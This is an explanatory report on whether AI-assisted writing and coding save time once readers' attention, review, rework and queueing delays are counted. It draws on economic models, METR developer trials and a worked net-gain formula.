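# Does AI-generated work create coordination costs that offset its gains?

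## Why cheap writing can be costly to read

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code in response to a written request. Office workers use it to draft reports, messages, slides and programs, and a draft that once took days can now take minutes. The people who receive the draft must still read it, check it and act on it.

Suppose a colleague asks an AI system for a plan to change a department's suppliers, gets twenty pages ten minutes later, and sends them to eight people who must respond. At 500 words a page, the plan is 10,000 words long. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) estimates from 190 studies that adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, one person needs 42 minutes to read the plan, and eight people need about five and a half hours in total. This doesn't include the time to check a price, ask what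 a paragraph means or write a reply.

Whether the plan is a gain or a loss depends largely on what it replaced, since the eight would have had to read a plan written without AI as well. If the colleague would otherwise have spent two working days on the same twenty pages, AI has saved nearly sixteen hours and may have added no reading time. If the colleague would otherwise have spent an hour on a two-page note, the note would have taken about an hour and a half in total to write and read. The AI version takes ten minutes to write and five and a half hours to read, or nearly six hours in total.

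The case raises two questions. The first is whether total hours still fall after including coordination overhead, the time people spend keeping shared work consistent (reading, replying, meeting, reviewing, reworking) rather than producing it. The second is whether anyone still makes the decisions. Eight busy people might skim the plan and approve it on Friday. The record would show eight approvals, but possibly nobody, including the colleague, would have thought about whether the department should change its suppliers. If this happened every week, the firm's total hours could fall a long way even though nobody might be making these decisions.

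### What the effort of writing used to do

Writing a twenty-page plan used to take a lot of work, which helped its readers. The work limited how many plans they received. It was also evidence that the author took the plan seriously, because someone who has spent two days on a proposal has probably thought about it and believes in it.

Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) applies the idea to written messages, which are more credible the more they cost the sender in time, effort or reputation. Oxide, a computer company, makes a similar point in its policy on language models. Readers presume that the writer has done the harder intellectual work, and Oxide regards this presumption as "a social contract of sorts" that AI-generated prose undermines. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines the problem in hiring. Employers could once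 take a proposal tailored to the job as a sign that the applicant had studied the job and wanted it. Applicants can now use AI to tailor a proposal with almost no effort, so employers learn less from it.

Gans (2024), in *How will Generative AI impact Communication?*, describes this mechanism with a small model. A sender chooses how much effort to put into a message, and the receiver notices that effort with some probability. Without AI, senders with something valuable to say can put in more effort than other senders would find worthwhile, and receivers read only the messages that show this effort. AI makes real effort harder to notice because it produces text that looks as if effort went into it. In this version of the model, receivers read fewer messages, and neither side gains.

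Reading speed has not changed. An author who takes sixteen hours to write 10,000 words writes about ten words a minute, and a reader can read them about twenty times as fast. The AI system in the example produced 1,000 words a minute, four times as fast as its readers can read. Checking may also take longer than before. A reader of the old plan could assume that its author had looked up the suppliers' prices, because writing about them otherwise would have been awkward. A reader of the new plan can't safely assume this.

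Workslop is AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the thinking needed to move the task forward, so the recipient must repair it. The word has spread through a survey by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* describes it as content that "masquerades as good work". Plenty of AI-assisted writing isn't workslop, but even a sound twenty-page plan takes 42 minutes to read.

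### Why senders do not count readers' time

The colleague who sends the plan weighs ten minutes of work against the credit for a thorough document. The five and a half hours come out of eight other people's time. Economists call this an external cost, meaning a cost that falls on people other than the one who made the decision.

A post on hidde.blog calls the workplace version "second-hand burdening" and illustrates it with two characters based on a mixture of real situations. Bob uses AI to write the product page for an air fryer in under two minutes. Alice, his manager, then spends almost a full day documenting its errors, including an incorrect voltage and two features that the product does not have. Ed Anderson, a professor at the University of Texas, says more generally that the benefits of AI to individuals are easy to see, while some of the costs to the organisation are largely invisible.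 If an employer asks staff only how much time AI saves them, it will learn about the time Bob saved but not the time Alice lost.

Before generative AI, economists had already studied how messages that are cheap to send can overload the people who receive them. Anderson and de Palma (2003), in *Information Congestion*, examined junk mail, spam and telemarketing, where senders compete for attention that none of them owns. Recipients decide how much attention to give based on the average value of the messages they receive. A sender who adds a weak message lowers that average without paying for the harm to other senders. Raising the cost of sending can therefore lead recipients to examine more messages, because the weak ones are no longer sent. Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, concluded that a charge on sending shifts screening from receivers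 to senders, who already know what their messages contain, and that under some conditions even the senders benefit. Loder, van Alstyne and Wash, in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communications*, proposed letting recipients set a sum that a stranger must put at risk to reach them.

The time it took to write something acted as such a charge, though nobody designed it that way, and AI has removed most of it. The comparison with spam is limited because colleagues share an employer and keep working together, so someone who wastes their time will probably hear about it. The burden on readers should therefore be smaller in a team of five than in a public inbox, where the sender may never learn who read the message.

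Software teams face the same imbalance, but have the advantage that their tools keep records. To change a shared program, a programmer opens a pull request, a proposed change that must wait for review before it is added. A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes and submits such changes with little human input. Every pull request, whether written by a person or an agent, adds to the review load, the hours that human reviewers need to check the work waiting for them. An agent can add to that load overnight, but reviewers have no more time the next day to deal with it.

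### Scarce attention and the paths between people

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote about the demands of information in a 1971 essay, "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", which Conversable Economist (2015) excerpts. He argued that information consumes its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". It follows that recipients' attention makes up more of the cost of information than producing and sending it does. Simon suggested that friends calculate what the *New York Times* cost them, including their reading time. The result usually alarmed them, though not enough to make them cancel their subscriptions.

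*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models how readers choose what to do with a research paper when the number of papers grows but their attention does not. A reader can ignore a paper, trust it unchecked, or check it and use it only if it is correct. Let *V* be the value of a correct paper to the reader, *D* the damage from a wrong one, and *ρ* the probability that this author is right. Ignoring the paper yields zero. Trusting it yields *ρV* − (1 − *ρ*)*D* on average. Checking it yields *ρV* − *c* on average, where *c* measures the scarce attention the check uses.

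With *V* = 1, *D* = 2 and *c* = 0.3, readers do best to check papers by authors whose *ρ* lies between 0.30 and 0.85, ignoring anyone below that range and trusting anyone above it. As writing gets easier, more papers compete for the same attention and *c* rises. At *c* = 0.6, the range narrows to between 0.60 and 0.70. As the effort of writing approaches zero, so does the share of papers that anyone checks, and readers rely on the author's reputation alone. A manager with forty documents waiting can also ignore, check or trust each one, though an office differs from a scientific field. The manager will probably approve the department head's plan without examining it and ignore the new employee's.

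Reading is only part of coordination, because the eight recipients may also have to agree with one another. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's Operating System/360 in the 1960s, gave the standard account of that effort in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He observed that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without talking, as in picking cotton. If each part of a task must be coordinated separately with every other part, the effort of communication grows as *n*(*n* − 1)/2, where *n* is the number of workers. Five people have 10 communication paths between them, and ten people have 45. This is part of the reasoning behind Brooks's law, that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

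The formula is closer to an upper bound than a forecast, since a well-organised team arranges its work so that most pairs rarely need to talk. It also counts communication paths but not how much communication each one carries, which is what AI changes most directly. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) extends Brooks's reasoning to teams in which every person works with AI agents. Its model includes the time people spend specifying, verifying and correcting work, the time each pair needs to keep their intentions consistent, and the time needed to integrate the results, which rises with the agents' output. Adding people shortens the first by dividing the work among them, but lengthens the other two.

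### How AI could reduce coordination

Readers can use an AI system too. Each of the eight recipients could ask for a one-page summary of the plan and read it in about two minutes, which would cut the group's total reading time from five and a half hours to 17 minutes. They could ask the system what the plan assumes about delivery dates instead of interrupting its author, and have it draft their replies. Someone who missed a meeting could read a short AI-generated account instead of asking a colleague what happened.

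Simon's essay argues that a computer or a new office reduces the demand on other people's attention only if it receives more information in their place than it produces, or in his words, if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". By this standard, an AI system saves attention when it turns three hundred customer messages into one page and uses up attention when it turns three bullet points into twenty pages. An organisation may well do both. If recipients then use AI to condense the twenty pages back to three bullet points, the sender could have sent the original points instead.

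AI can also help readers by making the original easier to follow, especially when its author writes in a second language. Gans has a second model for this case, which a numerical example helps explain. Suppose one message in five is worth 30 minutes to its reader, the rest are worth nothing, and reading any message takes 10 minutes. The average message is then worth 6 minutes, less than the time it takes to read, so the reader ignores them all. Now suppose senders can pay to make a message clearer, which halves the reading time to 5 minutes. While clarity is fairly expensive, only senders with something valuable to say pay for it. The reader opens only the clear messages and gains an average of 5 minutes per message sent. When AI makes clarity so cheap that everyone buys it, the reader opens everything and gains an average of 1 minute per message. The reader is still better off than when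 ignoring every message, but much worse off than when only the valuable messages were clear, while senders gain at each step.

Managers might gain more than other readers. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, supposes that each subordinate takes up a fixed share of a manager's time and that AI reduces the routine part of that share. If the share starts at one tenth, a manager can coordinate ten people. If AI could drive it toward zero, team size would have no limit. Farach, who works at Microsoft, argues that some decisions may still need a person, such as an editor's choice to run a contested story, and that these would set a floor on the share. With a floor of one fiftieth, a manager could coordinate at most fifty people, five times the original team, no matter how much AI was used. Farach assumes this floor and does not claim to have measured it.

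Brooks's formula also implies that AI can reduce communication if it makes teams smaller. If AI lets five people do what used to take ten, the number of paths between them falls from 45 to 10, and the smaller team could exchange four times as much along each path and still communicate less in total. A firm that keeps all ten people and doubles its output still has 45 paths.

In Kuhle's model, with readers' attention fixed, the range of authors whose work gets checked widens only if AI reduces the effort of checking by a larger proportion than the effort of writing. If writing takes a tenth of the effort it did before and checking takes a twentieth, readers again read newcomers' work and check the work of established authors. If checking still takes half the effort it did before, the range keeps shrinking, even though each check is easier.

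Easier checking also bears on the question about decisions. The eight people who read a one-page summary have saved five hours, but they will catch a flaw in the plan only if it still shows in the summary. If one AI system wrote both, a mistake in the plan may well reappear in the summary. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let people judge AI output correctly when there is too much of it, or it is too hard, to check unaided. One such method is to have a second AI system look for errors in the first one's work. The eight readers would need something like this to spend two minutes each on the plan and still be the ones who decide about the suppliers.

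## Set up the account: time saved, time lost and time spent waiting

To find out whether a piece of AI-assisted work saves time overall, a team can estimate a few quantities and put them into one sum:

net gain = author's time saved − (number of readers × extra reading time) − review time − (chance of an escaped error × rework time)

An escaped error is one that nobody catches before people start using the work, and rework is the effort people later put into correcting it. Multiplying the chance of an escaped error by the time it takes to correct gives the average rework time per document, although most documents will need no rework and a few will need a lot.

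Suppose AI saves the author of a report 120 minutes. Eight colleagues each need 10 minutes more to read it than they would a report written without AI, or 80 extra minutes in total. There is a 15% chance that an error is missed and takes 120 minutes to correct, so rework takes 18 minutes on average. If nobody has to approve the report, the net gain is 120 − 80 − 18 = 22 minutes. With ten readers, the gain shrinks to 2 minutes, and with eleven it becomes a loss of 8 minutes. If a manager has to spend an extra 25 minutes approving the report, the team loses 3 minutes even with eight readers.

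The number of readers matters so much because the author saves time once, while each reader loses time separately. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) describes the same pattern in scientific papers, where an author structures an argument once and everyone who wants to verify it must reconstruct it. Any reduction in reading time is also multiplied by the number of readers. If the author spends 20 of the 120 saved minutes tightening the report, and this halves the extra reading time, the net gain rises from 22 minutes to 42. If AI makes a report quicker to read than the old version, every additional reader adds to the gain.

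OpenAI used a shorter version of this sum in *GDPval* (2025), which compared AI models with experienced professionals on realistic work tasks. It added the model's time, the expert's time to review the result, and the expert's full working time multiplied by the chance that the result was not good enough. On average, the tasks took experts 404 minutes, and reviewing a result took 109 minutes. GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, produced drafts 90 times as fast as the experts, but graders preferred its drafts to the experts' own work 39% of the time. If an expert reviews every draft and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the work gets done 1.12 times as fast as without AI.

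A better model would raise that figure, but Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that even a perfect model with instant drafts would make this workflow at most about 3.7 times as fast, because the review alone takes 109 of the original 404 minutes. Only speeding up or skipping the review would raise that limit.

### Counting the author's time and the errors

The author's time saved should be calculated after subtracting the time spent writing the request, waiting for the AI system and checking the result. *Human Oversight and Overload* (Gəruslu, 2026), a column on software teams that reports no measurements of its own, describes work that is easy to leave out of this calculation. Engineers who asked for a moderately complex piece of code received long answers with several alternative versions and optional extras, and then had to work out which version fitted the rest of their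 system. Gəruslu argues that the net gain turns negative when reviewing and integrating such output takes more effort than generating it saved.

How much time the author saves also depends on how carefully they check the draft. Lijo imagines two analysts who use AI to write a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. The first checks the draft against the original company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second only reads the draft and finishes in six. The second analyst has saved 28 more minutes of their own time, but their brief still contains two wrong figures that somebody else may have to find.

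The time lost to an escaped error is often the hardest number to estimate, and Lijo suggests working backwards instead of guessing. In the example with eight readers, 40 minutes of the gain remain before any rework. With a 15% chance of an error, the report still saves time on average as long as correcting an error takes less than 40 ÷ 0.15, or about 267 minutes, which Lijo calls the "break-even defect cost". A manager may not know the average correction time but will often know whether it is more or less than four and a half hours.

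Lijo applies the method to a trial in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task that the researchers expected GPT-4, an older model, to handle badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them reached the right answer. Those given GPT-4 and an overview of how to use it took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right. AI saved 11.5 minutes per consultant but added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred, so it saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. Correcting advice that a client has already acted on would usually take much longer.

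These calculations use the increase in errors because people also make mistakes without AI. If 5% of the reports in the first example would have needed rework anyway, AI raises that share by only 10 percentage points. The added rework then averages 12 minutes per report instead of 18, and the net gain is 28 minutes. Lijo recommends that someone audit finished work from both groups without knowing which pieces involved AI. If AI catches more of the author's mistakes than it adds, the last term of the sum becomes a gain.

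### Choosing whose time counts

The sum should include the time of everyone whose time the employer pays for, and a public body may also want to include the time of citizens who receive its letters.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how far the interests of a worker and an employer can diverge. In the model, a worker either does a task by hand or gives it to AI and decides how much effort to put into checking the output. The worker weighs the reward for success and the penalty for failure against the effort. The employer has more at stake in the result and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort.

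In the model's illustrative example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and AI succeeds 65% of the time. If doing the task by hand takes two units of effort, and the worker can't spot AI errors and so doesn't check, handing the task to AI leaves the worker 0.6 units better off and the employer 2 units worse off. The worker judges the AI system correctly and delegates because that is the best choice given what the worker stands to gain and lose. Huang and colleagues also find that small differences in the ability to check can produce large differences in behaviour. A worker just below a certain level of skill may hand over everything unchecked, while a slightly better one checks carefully.

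Official methods can also leave out readers' time. The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026) is guidance for departments that want to justify spending on technology. To value the productivity benefit of an AI tool, a department identifies the affected jobs and tasks, estimates how long staff spend on them and values the time saved at average salaries. These steps don't count the time people spend reading or approving the output. A separate formula for errors multiplies the reduction in their number by the average cost of reprocessing one. A department could use this formula to record a loss if errors rose, but the department would have to add readers' time itself.

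Measuring in salaries instead of minutes can change the result. If each reader's time costs one and a half times as much as the author's, the 80 minutes of reading in the first example cost as much as 120 minutes of the author's time. The author's saving then only just covers the reading, so the 18 minutes of rework become a net loss. This will be common where junior staff write and senior staff read.

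### Choosing what to compare with

Every term in the sum is a difference from what would have happened without AI. *GDPval* makes this comparison only partly, because it counts the time an expert spends reviewing AI output but assumes that nobody reviews work by human professionals, although it acknowledges that supervisors commonly do. If every human-written version also took 109 minutes to review, including those written after a failed AI draft, GPT-5's speed-up would rise from 1.12 to about 1.2.

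The comparison is getting harder because fewer people work without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, repeated an experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do any of their work without AI. METR thinks their absence probably made the measured speed-up too small. Timing was also unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once. A team that has not yet adopted a tool can still record how long its work takes, including reading and corrections. Once everyone uses the tool, the team will mostly have to rely on people's guesses.

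The other difficulty is that people do different work once they have AI. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes. The engineer still spends four hours on each activity, and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The increase in value depends on how useful the four extra pull requests are, which neither number measures. If value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, which makes a balanced mix worth more than a lopsided one, the increase is 41%.

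Under simplifying assumptions, including that people choose their tasks well, the gain in value always lies between the gain on the old tasks and the gain on the new tasks. The range can be wide. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain is 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. METR calls tasks that people do only because AI has made them faster "Cadillac tasks".

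Technical workers seem to notice that AI increases their speed more than the value of their work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 of them between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times. METR is cautious about the size of these figures, partly because developers in its earlier experiment overestimated the time savings by an average of 40 percentage points.

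So an author can't count time saved on a document that nobody would otherwise have written towards the net gain. If the twenty-page plan to change suppliers replaced a two-page note, the colleague can count only the hour or so that the note would have taken. The extra eighteen pages may help readers choose a better supplier, but the team should estimate that benefit separately.

### From hours to waiting times

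Even if a team does all this and finds a clear gain in hours, its customers may wait longer than before. The sum includes the time people spend working on a task, but not the time the task spends in a queue before anyone starts on it. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that working time can fall while waiting time rises.

The model treats a team as a single pool of attention and has tasks arrive at random moments. A task might be an insurance claim, a customer's question or a code change. If the team is busy, the task joins a queue. Without AI, people do the whole task. With AI, a draft appears at almost no human cost, a person reviews it, and in some cases an error escapes and the task comes back as rework. The human time an AI-assisted task needs is therefore

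review time + rework time, if an error escapes.

Suppose a team can supply one hour of attention per hour, as one person always on duty would. Tasks done by hand vary in length but average one hour. Every AI-assisted task takes 0.4 hours to review, and one in ten needs another four hours of rework, for a total of 4.4 hours. The average is 0.4 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.8 hours, so AI reduces human time per task by a fifth, even with rework included.

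Utilisation is the work arriving per hour divided by the work the team can clear per hour. If a new task arrives every two hours on average, or 0.5 tasks an hour, utilisation is 50% without AI and 40% with it. AI has helped by this measure too, because the team has more free time.

The average wait also depends on how much tasks vary in length. A four-hour task is four times as likely as a one-hour task to be in progress when a new task arrives. The new task then waits an average of two hours for it to finish, rather than half an hour, so the four-hour task causes sixteen times as much of this kind of delay. The formula for the wait therefore uses the average of the squared task times, called the second moment. In the example, the second moment is 1.25 for tasks done by hand and 0.9 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 4.4² = 2.08 for AI-assisted tasks. The tasks that come back are a tenth of the AI-assisted total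 but account for more than nine tenths of the 2.08.

The formula itself dates from the early 1930s and bears the names of Felix Pollaczek and Aleksandr Khinchine. When a team has one hour of attention available per hour, it reads

average wait = (arrival rate × second moment) ÷ (2 × (1 − utilisation)).

When a new task arrives, the expected work left on the task in progress is half the arrival rate multiplied by the second moment. At 0.5 tasks an hour, this is 0.31 hours without AI and 0.52 hours with it. Dividing by the share of time the team is free adds the wait for tasks already in the queue. Without AI, the average wait is 0.31 ÷ 0.5, or about 0.63 hours. With AI, it is 0.52 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.87 hours. AI has shortened the average task by 12 minutes but lengthened the average wait by about 14, so customers get their answers slightly later than before.

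*The Convoy Effect* (2026) compares this kind of delay to a slow truck on a one-lane road, where every car behind it must drive at the truck's speed. Most of the AI-assisted tasks in the example are faster than anything the team did before, but they wait longer because they sometimes get stuck behind a task that takes more than half a day.

### When AI lengthens the wait and when it shortens it

When more work arrives, the comparison can come out the other way. The table shows the example at four arrival rates.

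| Tasks per hour | Utilisation without AI | Average wait without AI | Utilisation with AI | Average wait with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.63 hours | 40% | 0.87 hours |
| 0.8 | 80% | 2.5 hours | 64% | 2.3 hours |
| 0.9 | 90% | 5.6 hours | 72% | 3.3 hours |
| 1.1 | 110% | grows without limit | 88% | 9.5 hours |

At 0.8 tasks an hour, the team without AI is free only a fifth of the time, so any reduction in its work shortens the queue considerably. The saving in average time now outweighs the delay from the occasional long task. In general, AI shortens the wait if

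second moment with AI ÷ second moment without AI < free time with AI ÷ free time without AI.

The left-hand side is 2.08 ÷ 1.25, or about 1.66, at every arrival rate. AI makes the wait longer at 0.5 tasks an hour, where the right-hand side is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, and shorter at 0.8 tasks an hour, where it is 0.36 ÷ 0.2 = 1.8. The two sides are equal at about 0.77 tasks an hour. Bartolucci and Vivo find almost the same crossing point, 0.76, in an illustration where AI reduces the average task from 1 hour to 0.85 hours.

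The table also shows what can happen when AI brings in more work. Suppose the team handled 0.8 tasks an hour by hand, with an average wait of 2.5 hours. If AI then makes drafting so easy that colleagues send the team 0.9 tasks an hour, the wait rises to 3.3 hours, even though each task takes less human time and utilisation falls from 80% to 72%. The team also completes an eighth more tasks. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the extra tasks were worth doing.

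A team shouldn't simply subtract waiting hours from the net gain, since people can do other things while they wait. An extra 15 minutes in the queue does no harm to a newsletter, but a claimant without income or a customer whose website is down may lose a great deal in that time. It makes sense to report the wait next to the net gain and to give it a monetary value only where the team knows what a delay costs.

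### When AI can relieve an overloaded team

A team with utilisation of 100% or more has a queue that keeps growing, and managers may hope that AI will rescue it. In the model, AI helps only if it reduces the total human time per task:

review time + (chance of an escaped error × rework time) < time to do the task by hand.

This condition doesn't depend on how quickly AI produces a draft. The example meets it, since 0.8 hours is less than 1 hour. If 15% of the drafts came back instead of 10%, the left-hand side would be 0.4 + 0.15 × 4 = 1 hour, and AI would give the team no relief.

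The team must also use AI for enough of its tasks. At 1.1 tasks an hour, the team in the example receives 1.1 hours of work per hour if it does everything by hand. To keep up, it has to remove more than 0.1 hours of that work. Each task it moves to AI saves 0.2 hours, so it needs to use AI for more than 45% of its tasks. Just above that share, the queue stops growing but remains very long. If the team uses AI for half of its tasks, utilisation is 99% and the average wait is about 92 hours. If it uses AI for all of them, the average wait falls to 9.5 hours. Above 1.25 tasks an hour, the queue grows without limit even if the team uses AI for everything.

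The condition can seem to hold when it doesn't, because people outside the team that caused the rework often have to do it. Suppose the escaped errors in the example go to a complaints department. The first team's records would show 0.4 hours per task, a saving of 60%, and its queue would almost disappear. But at 0.5 tasks an hour, the complaints department would receive an extra 0.2 hours of work every hour, enough to occupy one person a fifth of the time. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore recommend following tasks after handover and recording any that come back, including through complaints and audits.

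### Limits of the queueing model

Bartolucci and Vivo built the model from queueing theory and chose its numbers to illustrate the mechanism. They did not test it on data from a working team, and several of its assumptions affect the results.

The formula treats everyone's attention as a single pool. In most organisations, junior staff handle routine cases and a few senior people approve the difficult ones. AI could leave the juniors with little to do while the seniors' queue grows, and an average over the whole team would hide this. Bartolucci and Vivo regard separate junior and senior stages as one of the most important extensions. In the meantime, a manager could apply the formula only to the people who must approve everything.

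The model also treats a task and its rework as one uninterrupted job, which probably exaggerates the delay. Errors are often found days later and return as new tasks. If this rework arrives at random times as separate four-hour jobs, the formula gives a wait of about 0.73 hours at 0.5 tasks an hour, compared with 0.87 hours when rework is part of the original job and 0.63 hours without AI. The team could then also choose which jobs to do first, and *The Convoy Effect* recommends serving short jobs before long ones. If the team always reviewed new drafts before starting on rework, new drafts would wait about 0.55 hours, less than tasks did before AI, and rework would wait about 0.92 hours. In this case, changing the order of work would remove most of the problem, as long as the corrections can wait.

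Real work also tends to arrive in bursts, for example before a deadline, but the model assumes that tasks arrive independently. Bursts make every queue longer. Bartolucci and Vivo expect them to worsen AI's disadvantage too, but the standard approximation they give for bursty arrivals gives the opposite result in this example. If the gaps between tasks have three times the variance that random arrivals would produce, the wait at 0.5 tasks an hour is about 1.6 hours without AI and 1.4 hours with it. This is because the delay that bursts add is proportional to the average task length, which AI has reduced. The approximation is most accurate for busy teams, so it is only rough at this arrival rate.

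The basic version holds the time per review constant, though in an extension busier reviewers check fewer drafts and spend less time on each. The basic version also treats all tasks as equally suitable for AI, so using AI on a larger share of them either always lengthens the wait or always shortens it, and the best choice is to use AI on every task or on none. But a real team can give AI the routine tasks, where errors are rare and easy to fix, and keep the unusual ones.

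The results depend most on the assumed error rate. If 5% of AI drafts came back for four more hours of work, rather than 10%, the average task would take 0.6 hours. With 0.5 tasks arriving an hour, the wait would be 0.4 hours, well below the 0.63 hours without AI. With the other numbers unchanged, AI lengthens the wait at that arrival rate only if more than about 8% of drafts come back. The error rate may fall as AI systems improve, and it will differ between kinds of task. A team that handles 80 tasks a month would see about four returns at 5% and eight at 10%, so it may need several months of records to tell which rate it has.

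## Measure the time authors save and what they do with it

To measure how much time AI saves authors, researchers have to estimate how long a task would have taken without it. They ask people, time people on tasks with and without AI, or use software records. But people often guess wrong, the tasks in timed experiments can differ from ordinary work, and software records show what people did but not whether AI saved them time.

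### Asking people

A survey is the cheapest of these methods and covers the most people. In its survey of technical workers, METR checked whether people gave consistent answers about how much value AI added to their work. In one version of the question, it asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. In another, it asked what fraction of that value they would have delivered in a month without AI. The second answer should have been roughly the reciprocal of the first, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy.

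METR then examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about earlier research on such overestimates, reported smaller gains than any other group. The sample may also overrepresent enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

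A modest overestimate of the time an author saves can hide a net loss for the team. In the earlier example of a report with eight readers and no approver, the author saves 120 minutes and the team saves 22 minutes overall. If the 120-minute figure is more than 22 minutes too high, the team has lost time.

### A trial in which developers felt faster but were slower

METR ran a trial in early 2025 that compared developers' beliefs about their speed with their measured speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers first listed the tasks they wanted to do, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because the list came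 first, AI couldn't change what counted as a task.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. On a task that would take two hours without AI, they would think they had saved 24 minutes when they had lost 23. Outside experts also predicted savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

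The developers could usually tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged how AI would change those times, so a manager can't assume that someone who plans projects well also knows how much time AI saves them.

Screen recordings of 74 tasks show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing requests, waiting for output and reviewing it. Reviewing and cleaning up the output took about 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI system's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might be why it felt faster, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that the developers were trading speed for ease.

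The slowdown result is now out of date, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed. The conditions also suited people better than AI, because the developers knew their projects very well and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues thought AI might speed up developers considerably on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The gap between how fast developers thought they were and how fast they actually were may outlast the slowdown, but it also rests on little evidence. In May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had measured both in the same people.

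The trial measured the time developers spent as authors, including making changes that reviewers asked for, but not the time reviewers spent.

### Why the follow-up could not settle the question

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the data, estimates that developers in the whole sample took 6% less time with AI.

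These figures are probably too low, partly because some developers declined to take part. Also, between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Another finished none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI.

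Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't change the other six, so it saves four of the twenty hours, or 20%. If the developer submits only those six tasks to the trial, the results will show no time saved. METR believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much.

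Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the tasks themselves, but then the tasks may not resemble real work. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found a 56% speed-up on writing a very basic web server. Few programmers spend most of their time on programs this simple, and the training data for AI models probably includes many similar ones.

In November 2026, METR ran a pilot in which every participant had AI (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Participants had up to eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly gave them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, or 1.8 times as fast.

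People have less reason to refuse such a trial because nobody has to work without AI. The trial shows that a newer model can save a lot of time compared with an older one, at least on this task. But it doesn't show how much time either model saves compared with working without AI, which we need to know to weigh the savings against coordination costs. The task's result could also be checked with a clock. There is no equivalent check for a supplier plan, so its author can't be sure that a draft is finished just because it arrived sooner.

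### Logging real work

The third approach is to let people work as usual and examine the records afterwards. METR (2026) did this with 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, who used the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful result by hand. METR divided this estimate by the time the staff member had spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times.

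METR regards these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain. In most of the 34 cases where people also estimated how long the work would take by hand, the AI model estimated a longer time. Its estimates were also for a generic engineer, although staff tend to do the tasks they are already quick at. When several staff members estimated their own speed-up for a few days, all their estimates were lower than the transcript figures. So estimates based on logs aren't always more cautious than survey answers, especially if someone still has to guess how long the work would have taken by hand.

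The time people spent working with AI is uncertain too. METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. This method would leave out most of a half hour spent reading the agent's code without typing, even though checking is the kind of work that AI adds.

Much of the work in the transcripts might also not have been done without AI. One person went through eight pull requests and judged that they wouldn't have done three and a half of them without AI. Those accounted for about 47% of the time AI had apparently saved them. The staff member with the largest speed-up ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. Running several agents at once can save time, but it also makes it easy to start tasks that nobody needs.

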